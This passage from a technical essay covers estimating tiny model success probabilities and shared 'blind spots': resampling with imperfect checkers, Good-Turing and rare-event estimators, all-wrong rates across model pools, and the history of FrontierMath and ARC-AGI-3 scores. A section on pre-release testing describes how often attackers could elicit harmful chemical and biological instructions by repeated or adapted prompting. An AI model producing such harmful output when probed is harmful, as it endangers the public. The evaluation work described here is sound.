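The score is highest at three samples. By then the system has answered most of the tasks it can solve, and nearly all further samples go to tasks on which every candidate is wrong. The critic eventually accepts one of those wrong candidates. The system returns a wrong answer on 57% of the blind-spot tasks at eight samples, and on almost all of them at a hundred. An imperfect critic therefore makes blind spots more harmful as the pool grows, because the system returns a wrong answer where it would otherwise have returned none.

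*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for real code. Its experiments penalized programs that passed the available unit tests but still had bugs. The benefit of more samples quickly shrank and then became negative, because models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and the remaining tasks produced more false acceptances.

Needing many attempts before a first acceptance can therefore be a warning sign that the accepted answer is wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked mathematics answers that an automatic checker had accepted and found that those that had taken more attempts were wrong more often. Judge models underestimated how often the checker was wrong.

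A stronger proposer does not necessarily reduce this problem. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, using its original tests as the check and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably subtler, so a weak test suite is more likely to miss them. The values of c and γ measured with one proposer may not hold for another, even with the same check.

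## Estimating very small success probabilities

All eight of GPT-5.4 nano's samples failed on each of 105 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Eight failures per task are too few to tell a blind spot from bad luck, and even thousands would leave some doubt.

### What a run of failures shows

Setting (1 − q)^n, the chance that n independent attempts all fail, to 5% and solving for q gives an upper bound:

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

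If q were above this bound, at least one of the n attempts would succeed with probability greater than 95%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on q |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 478 | 0.625% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The fourth row's value, 0.00625, is the threshold ε below which a pool of eight samples will almost surely contain no success. Showing that a task's success probability is below ε takes 478 failures, 60 times the pool size. The factor of 60 also holds for larger pools, so a system that draws 100 patches per bug would need about 6,000 failures on a task to establish a blind spot.

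These figures assume that attempts are independent. If 30,000 runs all rely on the same search of the code, and that search missed the right file, the runs provide little more evidence than a single run.

They also assume that the experimenter chose the task before seeing the results. Out of 500 tasks, a few with a fairly high q will fail eight times by chance, and these will be among the tasks people examine. A bound that holds for all 500 tasks at once requires replacing 0.05 with 0.05/500. Eight failures then show only that q is below 68%.

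The probability that a failed task is a blind spot depends on the other tasks, so the 95% does not measure it. In the earlier benchmark, q is 0.5 on 60 tasks, 0.05 on 20 and one in a million on the last 20. On average, 33.5 tasks fail eight times in a row, and 60% of those are one-in-a-million tasks. Among tasks that fail 64 times in a row, the share is 96%. But this calculation uses the true distribution of q, which an experimenter would have to estimate.

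### Impossible and nearly impossible tasks

Estimating that distribution runs into a problem that more tasks cannot solve. Compare two large benchmarks, with two samples per task:

| | Half the tasks impossible | No task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Values of q | 0 on 50% of tasks, 0.4 on 50% | 0.1 on 80% of tasks, 0.6 on 20% |
| No success in two samples | 68% | 68% |
| One success | 24% | 24% |
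| Two successes | 8% | 8% |
| Coverage with unlimited samples | 50% | 100% |

The expected results are identical, so even a million tasks would not show which benchmark the samples came from. A third sample per task would distinguish them, because the share of tasks with no success would be 60.8% on the first and 59.6% on the second. However, k samples per task provide information only about the averages of q, q², and so on up to q^k. For every k, two benchmarks can agree on all of those averages even though only one contains impossible tasks.

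Very small values of q cause the same difficulty in a simpler way. With 10,000 attempts at each of the 20 one-in-a-million tasks, there is an 82% chance that all 200,000 attempts fail, just as they would if q were zero.

An estimate of the share of tasks with q = 0 therefore depends on an assumption about small values of q. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes the same requirement in ecology, where methods that estimate the total number of species assume a known minimum for how rare a species can be. For the same reason, Sunkaraneni and colleagues treat their plateau between 8 and 16 patches as "evidence of saturation" rather than as a measurement of the floor from Lemma 2.

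### Fitting a distribution of q

For many purposes, the exact floor matters less than coverage with a larger number of samples, k. One way to predict coverage is to assume a form for the distribution of q across tasks, fit it to the observed successes, and average 1 − (1 − q)^k over the fitted distribution. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Beta distribution.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improved the fitting step by using a beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count of successes when q follows a Beta curve. An earlier method first converted each task's results into an observed success rate, which is zero for many hard tasks. They predicted coverage for up to 1,000 attempts from much smaller samples and compared the predictions with records of 10,000 attempts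 per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their predictions were the most accurate, while a standard power-law fit often predicted coverage above 100%.

A Beta distribution gives no task a success probability of exactly zero, so its predicted coverage approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. The SWE-bench results suggest that this can overestimate coverage. A Beta distribution fitted to GPT-5.4 nano's average success rate (68.4%) and its coverage with eight patches (79.0%) predicts 81.4% coverage with sixteen, a gain of about 12 tasks, but the actual gain was one task. The fit uses only two summary figures, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

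A zero-inflated beta distribution adds a group of tasks with q = 0 and fits its size along with the curve. A group of about 20% of the tasks would remove most of the discrepancy. However, a group of the same size with q = 0.0001 would fit equally well, since 16 attempts at each of 100 such tasks would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time. The size of the fitted group therefore measures how many tasks are far beyond the current budget, whether or not they are impossible.

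Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure q much below 0.0001 with 10,000 attempts per problem, so their tests can't show how well the method handles rarer successes.

They also allocate samples unevenly, because results on hard tasks are more informative about coverage at large k. If q were already known, their formula would give the most samples to tasks with q near 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for predictions at k = 1,000. In practice, they always sample next from the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. This rule depends on their assumption that q is above zero on every task. If even one task is impossible, it never gets a first success, so every other task is dropped after one success and the rest of the budget goes to the impossible one. A cap on attempts per task would prevent this.

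### Extending a power law

Other forecasts fit a curve directly to coverage. In several published experiments, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants. This curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

Coverage can follow such a curve when many tasks have q near zero, as with the Beta distribution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this condition is necessary. A power law with exponent b requires the density of tasks near q = 0 to be proportional to q^(b−1), apart from some technical conditions. There must be just enough very hard tasks to keep the curve on the power law as the easier ones get solved. Without them, the law fails. For example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, eventually complied with every harmful request in one test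 set, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

When some tasks are impossible, the power law instead overestimates coverage at large sample counts, because coverage levels off below 100%. In the 100-task benchmark, coverage is 31.0% with one sample and 66.5% with eight. Extending a power law through those two points gives 89% with 100 samples and 99% with 10,000, but the true figures are 79.9% and 80.2%.

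A curve's good fit at small k is only weak evidence that it will hold at larger k. Kazdan and colleagues note that all the points on such a curve come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated and the fit looks more certain than it is. The number of unsolved tasks can also fall quickly at first as moderately hard tasks are solved, which hides the slower progress on very hard tasks until k is large.

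### Counting tasks solved only once or twice

Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed from the species it found only once or twice. In the 1940s the naturalist Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new butterflies he would find if he went back to Malaya for another two years. Corbet had trapped 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. As Orlitsky and colleagues recount, Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer by adding and subtracting these counts in turn:

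118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species

On a benchmark, each task corresponds to a species, and one attempt at every task corresponds to a trapping trip. The related Good-Turing estimate gives the expected number of new species on one more trip. If a model has made eight attempts at every task and solved four of the tasks exactly once, a ninth attempt at every task should add about 4/8 = 0.5 newly solved tasks.

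These estimates don't assume a curve for q, but they work best when successes are rare. The alternating sum subtracts one for every task the model solved in all eight attempts, which makes no sense. Smoothed versions give less weight to high counts.

Smoothing also allows predictions further ahead, up to a limit. Orlitsky and colleagues prove that a smoothed estimate from n samples can predict what about n log n further samples would find, and that no method can guarantee much more for every distribution. For 100 attempts per task, n log n is about 460 (using the natural logarithm), so predictions can cover a few hundred more attempts, give or take a constant factor, but a task with q = 0.0001 typically needs thousands of attempts to produce a success.

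Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) went beyond this limit in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked language models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems and checked the names against reference sources. GPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and the smoothed estimate was that it would name 1,189 if given 100 times as many queries. The logarithm of the 600,000 requested names is only about 13, so the theorem behind the limit doesn't guarantee this estimate, though it could still be right.

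In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) also start from Good-Turing estimates, but they use the term "blind-spot mass" for a different quantity, the share of situations in a system's real use for which its data contain fewer than τ examples. They studied wristbands that recognise the wearer's activity, where a situation might combine an activity, such as walking, with the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. With τ = 5, they estimated the mass at about 95%, and they found a similar figure for primary diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

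Their figure depends on how many examples the data contain, not on how often a model succeeds. The two can differ widely, since a model may handle a situation it has never seen or fail at one with thousands of examples. Dividing the same situations more finely also raises the figure, as when adding tilt and intensity turned 14 activities into 78 states.

In their experiments, Pal and colleagues set the probability of each situation to its observed frequency instead of using a Good-Turing estimate. This gives unseen situations a probability of zero, so the calculation always returns zero at τ = 1, where the Good-Turing method is meant to estimate the unseen share.

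### Scoring a known solution

All the methods so far need at least a few successes somewhere in the data. When a correct solution is already available, the model can instead score it directly. One pass over the text gives the probability of each token, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would write exactly that text.

q is the sum of these probabilities over all correct answers, so the probability of a single correct answer is only a lower bound on q. Suppose a known patch for the calendar bug is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. The product is about 0.00003, yet the model might fix the bug half the time with patches that use other variable names or a different layout. A probability above ε for one known answer therefore rules out a blind spot, but a lower one is only weak evidence that a blind spot exists.

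The score must also reflect how the proposer will be run. If nucleus sampling discards one of the patch's tokens, the probability of sampling that exact text is zero, however high its score. Many models also write out their reasoning before the patch. Scoring the patch straight after the bug report gives its probability when the model skips that reasoning. Including the reasoning would require averaging over every possible line of it, which is impractical.

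Jones, Tong and colleagues used this shortcut in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to study harmful instructions. In most of their experiments, they computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken far more compute. They warn that this probability may not reflect the chance that the model gives useful instructions in other words.

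### Revealing part of a solution

A known solution can also serve as a hint. The experimenter gives the model the first part of it, counts how often the model completes the rest, and repeats the test with shorter parts. For the calendar bug, the hints might be the file name, then the function, then the first changed line. If naming the file raises the success rate from almost nothing to 60%, the main difficulty is finding the file.

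The success rate with a hint constrains q, the success rate without one, but doesn't measure it. If the model could have written the hint itself, q is at least the probability that it writes the hint times its success rate afterwards. Suppose 30,000 unaided attempts have all failed, so q is probably below 0.0001, and the model succeeds half the time after the hint. Then the model probably writes that hint by itself less than once in 5,000 attempts.

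The success rate depends heavily on what the hint contains. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems whose answers are expressions. Given only the numbers that begin the solution, the model succeeded at a rate of 0.002, or about once in 464 attempts. Adding the first operator raised the rate to 0.017. Given about 171 tokens of text from a successful solution, the model succeeded at a rate of 0.998. Such text can include the plan for the remaining steps, so the high rate may only show that the model can follow a plan.

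A second control is the success rate with no hint. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model continue from the first part of its own answers to MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 89.0% from the first tenth and 94.0% from the first half. The model reached 87.6% by a majority vote of eight fresh attempts, so these high accuracies are not strong evidence that the openings contained the key steps.

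The hard step also comes at different points in different answers. *PS-PPO* (2026) sampled 32 continuations from the halfway point of each answer by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. For 17% of the answers that turned out to be correct, fewer than 80% of the continuations succeeded. Testing only one length of hint could therefore miss the hard step.

### Sampling rare successes on purpose

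Importance sampling estimates q by drawing answers from a modified model that succeeds more often, then correcting for the change. It weights each success by the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

Suppose every working patch must begin with a token that the model chooses one time in a million, and that patches beginning with it work half the time. The success probability q is then 0.0000005. If we sample instead from a version of the model that chooses this token half the time, a quarter of the patches work, and each working patch gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. The average contribution per sample is 0.25 × 0.000002 = 0.0000005, which equals q. A hundred samples would estimate q to within about 17%, while ordinary sampling would need about 67 million for the same precision.

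The estimate can be far too low if the modified model rarely produces some kinds of successful answer. Suppose the original model also produces a second kind of fix once in 100,000 attempts, which makes q about 20 times larger. If the modified model almost never produces this second fix, it will usually still give the old estimate, and nothing in the samples will show that anything is missing. When the second fix does appear, its very large weight makes the estimate jump.

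Someone also has to find a success first. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs cause rare outputs in very small models that always choose the most probable token. Importance sampling beat both ordinary sampling and a method that extrapolated from the models' internal activity. But they warn that importance sampling will probably fail when it is hard to find even one input that causes the rare output.

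In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues fixed the prompt and estimated the chance of particular outputs, which is closer to measuring q. They trained a copy of the model to make each event more likely, using a score that gave partial credit, and limited how far the copy could drift from the original. On one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. For events below one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

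Another method is splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes as replacing one very rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose success requires passing three stages, and one in a hundred attempts passes each stage. The probability of success is then one in a million. If 1,000 partial answers start the first stage, about ten pass. Those ten are copied to make 1,000 for the second stage, and the same is done for the third. This gives about ten successes per stage and uses 3,000 partial answers in all. Ordinary sampling needs about ten million complete answers to get ten successes.

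In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea without training a second model. At set points they group the partial answers by how promising they look, copy those in rare, promising groups and drop some from the common ones. They adjust their weights so each group's total stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that succeeded. They prove that this estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, but if the groups are chosen poorly, often no answers succeed and the estimate is zero.

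Splitting therefore needs a signal of progress. The ideal signal would be the probability that a partial answer ends in success, but Yang and colleagues note that at the first token this is the same probability one wants to estimate. If the only difficulty is reaching one unlikely idea, the earlier stages may give no sign of it. These methods also need access to the model's probabilities or internal activity, and they have mainly been tested on particular words or harmful text. It is still unclear how well they would estimate the chance of a correct patch.

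### A blind spot belongs to a setup

Every method above estimates q for one prompt, one set of tools, one temperature and one length limit. Changing any of these can change q, as temperature seemed to do on the sine-function problem. Similarly, a model might almost never fix the calendar bug from the report alone but often fix it once it can run the code.

The limit on computation can matter even more. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested a model that solves puzzles by repeating the same computation, normally for 16 steps. The model left 408 puzzles unsolved after 16 steps, but it solved 283 of them when it continued for up to 512. At step 16, its internal state looked much the same on those 283 as on the rest, and the rest were no harder by the data set's ratings. A language model that runs out of tokens halfway through a proof may likewise seem to have a blind spot when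 it only needs more tokens.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) defines a strict ceiling on coverage only for a fixed procedure. An estimate of blind-spot mass should therefore come with the prompt, tools, temperature, token limit and sample budget. Without these details, "the model cannot solve 20% of these tasks" could mean only that the model failed with one prompt and a short token limit.

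Pooling attempts from several setups doesn't avoid this. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts 100 times each and sees no success. The 1,000 failures show that the average q across the prompts is below 0.3%, but any one prompt could still have a q of almost 3%.

### Failed attempts at dangerous tasks

Before releasing a model, developers may test whether it can help make a weapon or break into a computer system. If it fails every time, the result puts an upper bound on its success rate in the tested setup but doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

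After 100 failures, the upper limit on q is still 3.0%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed 26% of the time with ten attempts and 95% of the time with 100. These figures are upper limits, not predictions, and the attacker would also have to recognise a success. But to show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 5,800 failures.

The gap is far wider for a public service. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If all of those were like the test prompts, 30,000 harmless test answers would still be consistent with up to 250,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering that upper bound to one a day would take about 7.5 billion harmless test answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that behaviour that never appears during development will become prominent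 in use.

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such behaviour from tests in which it does not appear. For each prompt, they measure p, the chance that it produces the harmful output, and extrapolate from how p grows among the most effective prompts. Suppose the highest p is 10^(−6) among 100 prompts and 10^(−4) among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest p will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. They fit this pattern to the ten highest values of p in the test.

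They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. 72% of the forecasts of p for the most effective prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

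This is more informative than a count of failures because it uses probabilities too small to show up as successes. It still assumes that the prompts people use later resemble those in the test, and the experiments covered only attackers who don't adapt. Real attackers can change the prompt after each refusal, add tools or allow the model more tokens, none of which the original test included.

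## Counting the tasks that no model solves

Estimating a very small q can take thousands of attempts at a single task. Measuring the all-wrong rate β, the share of tasks that every model in a set fails, takes much less work because each model has to answer each task only once. The experimenter records the grades in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, then counts the columns that contain nothing but failures. In this small example, 1 marks a wrong answer:

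| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Task 10 is the only task that no model solves, so the observed β is 10% and a perfect router would score 90%. Model A, the best of the three, scores 70%. The 20-point gap comes from tasks 8 and 9, which A fails and another model solves.

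Ten tasks are too few to estimate β reliably, as the Clopper-Pearson interval shows. If K of n tasks are solved by no model, the lower end of the 95% interval is the β at which K or more such tasks would appear only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the β at which K or fewer would appear only 2.5% of the time. For one such task in ten, the interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%.

When K is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Showing that β is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 tasks with no joint failures. The interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the models will do. It also applies only to the models in the table, and adding models does not make it narrower.

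### A limit on what combining models could gain

Chen uses the lower end of the interval, β_lo, to limit what any router, vote or cascade could add to the best single model:

gain ≤ (1 − β_lo) − a

where a is the best model's accuracy. He calls this a certificate. It uses the lower end because the smallest plausible β gives the highest plausible ceiling. The accuracy a is an estimate too, so a careful user replaces it with its own lower confidence limit.

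Suppose every model fails the same 200 out of 1,000 tasks, and a model chosen in advance as the best solves 780. A perfect router would solve 800, a gain of two percentage points on this sample. The confidence interval for β starts at 17.6%, so the ceiling could be as high as 82.4%, while the best model's accuracy could be as low as about 75.3%. The certified limit on the gain is therefore about seven points. If that gain would not justify running several models, the designer can drop the idea without training a router.

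The certificate covers only choices among the answers in the table, so a system that samples each model eight times needs a new table.

### No question that defeats 67 models

Chen built such tables for 67 models from 21 providers, with one answer per question at temperature 0. The best-documented case is MATH-500, where 330 questions had answers from every model. According to the September 2026 update of *CO · FAILURE*, at least one model solved each of the 330, so the interval for β runs from zero to 1.1%. The first version had counted 17 questions that no model solved, but all 17 were evaluation errors.

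The best model scored 98.8%, failing four of the 330 questions. At least one other model solved each of those four, so a perfect router would have gained 1.2 percentage points.

The certificate allows a larger gain, up to 4.8 points. With K at zero, β_lo is also zero and the certified ceiling is a trivial 100%, so the limit on the gain depends only on the best model's accuracy. Chen puts the lower limit for that accuracy at 95.2%. This is well below 98.8% because picking the top scorer out of 67 favours a lucky model, and he allows for this by making each model's limit stricter. If he had named the best model in advance, its lower limit would have been about 96.9% and the certified gain 3.1 points.

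A β near zero means the ceiling is high, so it is not an argument against combining models. On MATH-500, combining models can gain little only because one model has almost reached that ceiling.

The audited counts for other benchmarks are similar, though the samples are smaller. Chen asked the science questions from GPQA-Diamond both with and without their answer options:

| Benchmark | Questions every model failed | 95% interval for β |
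|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0 of 330 | 0 to 1.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answers | 1 of 124 | 0.02% to 4.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 0 of 54 | 0 to 6.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 0 of 54 | 0 to 6.6% |

Raters who did not know the results judged the one MMLU-Pro question that no model solved to be ambiguous. Every question from AIME, from a harder set of MATH problems and from competitive programming was solved by at least one model. Shared blind spots therefore seem rare on these tests when the pool is this large, although β could still be several percent on the smaller tests.

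### Did the routers' failure survive the audit?

A high ceiling is useful only if a router can pick a model that will answer a given question correctly. Chen tested four routers that chose among 15 models, using a mix of arithmetic, general knowledge, school science and MATH-500 questions. The best single model scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%.

| Router | Share of the possible gain captured |
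|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Boosted decision trees that predict whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Classifier that predicts the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths | 0% |

GPT-5-mini captured none of the gain because it sent every question to the best single model. Chen's explanation is that a question's wording gives little indication of which model will be right when good models disagree. But the results are imprecise. The interval around the 9% runs from −67% to 50%, so that router could have captured half the gain.

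These figures date from June 2026, before the audit, and the September update gives no new results for the routers. On MATH-500, a perfect router's gain for the 67 models fell from 11.2 points in the first version to 1.2 in the corrected one, so some of the gain that the routers missed may never have existed. GPT-5-mini's zero would stay the same under any regrading that left the same model in first place, but the other three percentages need recalculating before anyone relies on them.

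### 127 runs of FrontierMath

Benchmarks on which one model scores 98.8% can contain few problems that no model solves. FrontierMath is much harder. Professional mathematicians wrote its original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Most answers are large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions, so a lucky guess is unlikely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark, which has three lower tiers and a very difficult Tier 4.

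In October 2025 the best score from a single run on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted the problems that any model had ever solved. If a model can find the right idea once, its successors can probably learn to find it reliably, so this count might indicate how many problems later models would solve reliably.

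Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on every problem 32 times, with ten times the usual token budget:

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Coverage | Gain from the last doubling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

In some earlier experiments, coverage grew with the logarithm of the number of runs, so each doubling added the same amount. Here each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, doubling to 64 runs would add another half a point and further runs would add nothing, so Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. It acknowledged that very slow growth without a limit would look the same.

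As a check, GPT-5 was given another 100 attempts at each of ten problems picked at random from the 125 that no model had solved in any run. All 1,000 attempts failed. This is good evidence that GPT-5 could not solve many of the 125 with a few more tries, but weaker evidence that it could not solve a moderate number. If 30 of the 125 had been solvable in 100 attempts, a random ten would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. A run of failures also cannot distinguish impossible problems from ones that GPT-5 would solve very rarely.

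Epoch AI then added every other run it had, 127 in all:

| Source of runs | Runs | Coverage | Problems solved by no other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch AI's public leaderboard | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Small experiments with three models | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |
| All together | 127 | 57% | |

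Of the 165 problems in total, 140 had been solved by at least two of the six sources. ChatGPT Agent was the main exception, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web. The solutions can't simply be looked up, but some require adapting an obscure result.

Epoch AI reached the 70% cap by adding allowances to the 57%. Extending the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent added seven points, on the generous assumption that the two would never solve the same new problem. Epoch AI had no curves to extend for the other models, so it added ChatGPT Agent's six points again for all of them together. It estimated that up to a third of the remaining 30% of problems might be faulty, so about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time.

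### Better models or a better answer key?

Within a year the scores were far above the cap. The guess applied only to the models of October 2025, so higher scores from later models don't by themselves contradict it. But Epoch AI also corrected the benchmark, so both the models and the benchmark had changed.

Early second reviews had led Epoch AI to estimate that about one problem in 20 contained an error. A later audit found errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists what happened to them on 12 June 2026:

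| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all scores were higher on the new version and that the models ranked in much the same order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

For Tiers 1–3, the published counts cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of corrected problems. No model had solved 125 of the private problems in October 2025, and the correction changed or removed 128, so in principle nearly every unsolved problem could have been faulty. Models also improved on the uncorrected version. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% in one run. Earlier models had together solved 57%, so that gain could have come entirely from solving the same problems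 more reliably.

The answer is clearer for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that nine of the 48 private problems had been solved by at least one model by October 2025. The total then rose to 17 with GPT-5.2 Pro and 20 with GPT-5.4. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 private problems that remained in the corrected version, in a run that began on 29 September 2026, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies its scores from Epoch AI's data file.

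So in October 2025 there were 39 problems that no model had solved. The June correction changed or removed at most 19 of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two more that Epoch AI had already dealt with in January, when it found a mistake in its grader and another in a problem statement. That leaves at least 18 problems that were sound from the beginning. The models' joint failure on these was real, and GPT-6.1 Sol has since solved them.

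OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original private problems with their solutions. This access alone would not explain a perfect score, which includes every problem still in the set from the 20 that Epoch AI holds back. Claude Fable 5, from a company without this access, had already solved about 36 of the 41.

Comparing scores, rather than counts of problems, leads to the same conclusion if either the model or the version of the benchmark stays fixed:

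| What changed on Tier 4 | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark corrected, same model (GPT-5 Pro) | 12.5% | 19.5% |
| Benchmark corrected, same model (GPT-5.5) | 35.4% | 72.5% |
| Same corrected benchmark, GPT-5 Pro replaced by GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.5% | 100% |

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that gives the scores for GPT-5.5, attributes the jump mostly to the corrections. The percentages correspond to 17 problems out of 48 and 29 out of 40, a difference of 12, which is also the number of Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI corrected. Corrections and removals could explain the whole jump only if GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem before and solved every corrected one afterwards. Variation between runs or a change of settings probably contributed.

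GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the uncorrected problems for the first time, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. In ten further runs at a cheaper setting, GPT-5.4 solved another that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* also describes a problem that was still unsolved at the time. The problem's author thought that models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he came across the problem in his own research, he tried to prove the assumption and found that the truth was more subtle.

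### ARC-AGI-3

Models overcame another set of joint failures even faster. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive environments whose rules it has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. When every model scores that low, β has to be high, because even ten models that each solve a different 1% of the tasks leave 90% unsolved.

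By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The almost 30 points it lost on the standard setup were therefore due to the setup and not to the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the previous model, presumably on a different setup, since that is well above its successor's score on the standard one.

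### How β depends on the table

Adding a model to the table can only lower the observed β or leave it unchanged. In the ten-task example, A and B both fail tasks 9 and 10, so β for those two models is 20%, and adding C lowers it to 10%. A count of zero for 67 models is therefore little evidence about β for a system that uses only three of them, which has to be counted from those three rows alone.

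In October 2025, leaving out ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs would have raised the share of FrontierMath problems that no model had solved from 43% to 48%. Leaving out all 32 of GPT-5's runs would have added only one problem to the unsolved set, although GPT-5 scored higher than ChatGPT Agent on a single run.

Drawing more samples from each model also lowers β. One run of GPT-5 left 71% of the problems unsolved and 32 runs left 54%, so a fair comparison between two pools needs the same number of attempts in each.

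The answer format can hide blind spots completely. Suppose that no model has any idea of the answer to a multiple-choice question, and each one guesses independently. The chance that all of them are wrong is:

| Number of models | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 5 | 24% | 59% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 12% |
| 67 | about 1 in 230 million | 0.09% |

If 67 models guessed independently among four options, we would expect a β of zero even if none of them knew any science. Guessing has a weaker effect in practice, because most models can choose the same tempting wrong option. Still, the β of zero on multiple-choice GPQA is poor evidence that the models have no shared blind spots.

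The free-response version is better evidence because guessing rarely works without options. Chen limited it to questions that make sense without options, and accuracy changed little between the two formats. But written answers need a judge, so β depends on the judge's standard. A panel of five models graded the answers, and by its normal verdict there were no questions that every model got wrong. When Chen counted an answer as correct only if all five judges accepted it, there were 4 such questions out of 54 (7.4%, with an interval from 2.1% to 17.9%).

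## Benchmark errors that look like blind spots

Grading errors can raise the count of all-wrong questions. If a problem's correct answer is 21 but the answer key lists 12, every model that solves the problem fails it. Drawing more samples or adding better models doesn't fix this, so in a table of grades the question looks the same as a shared blind spot.

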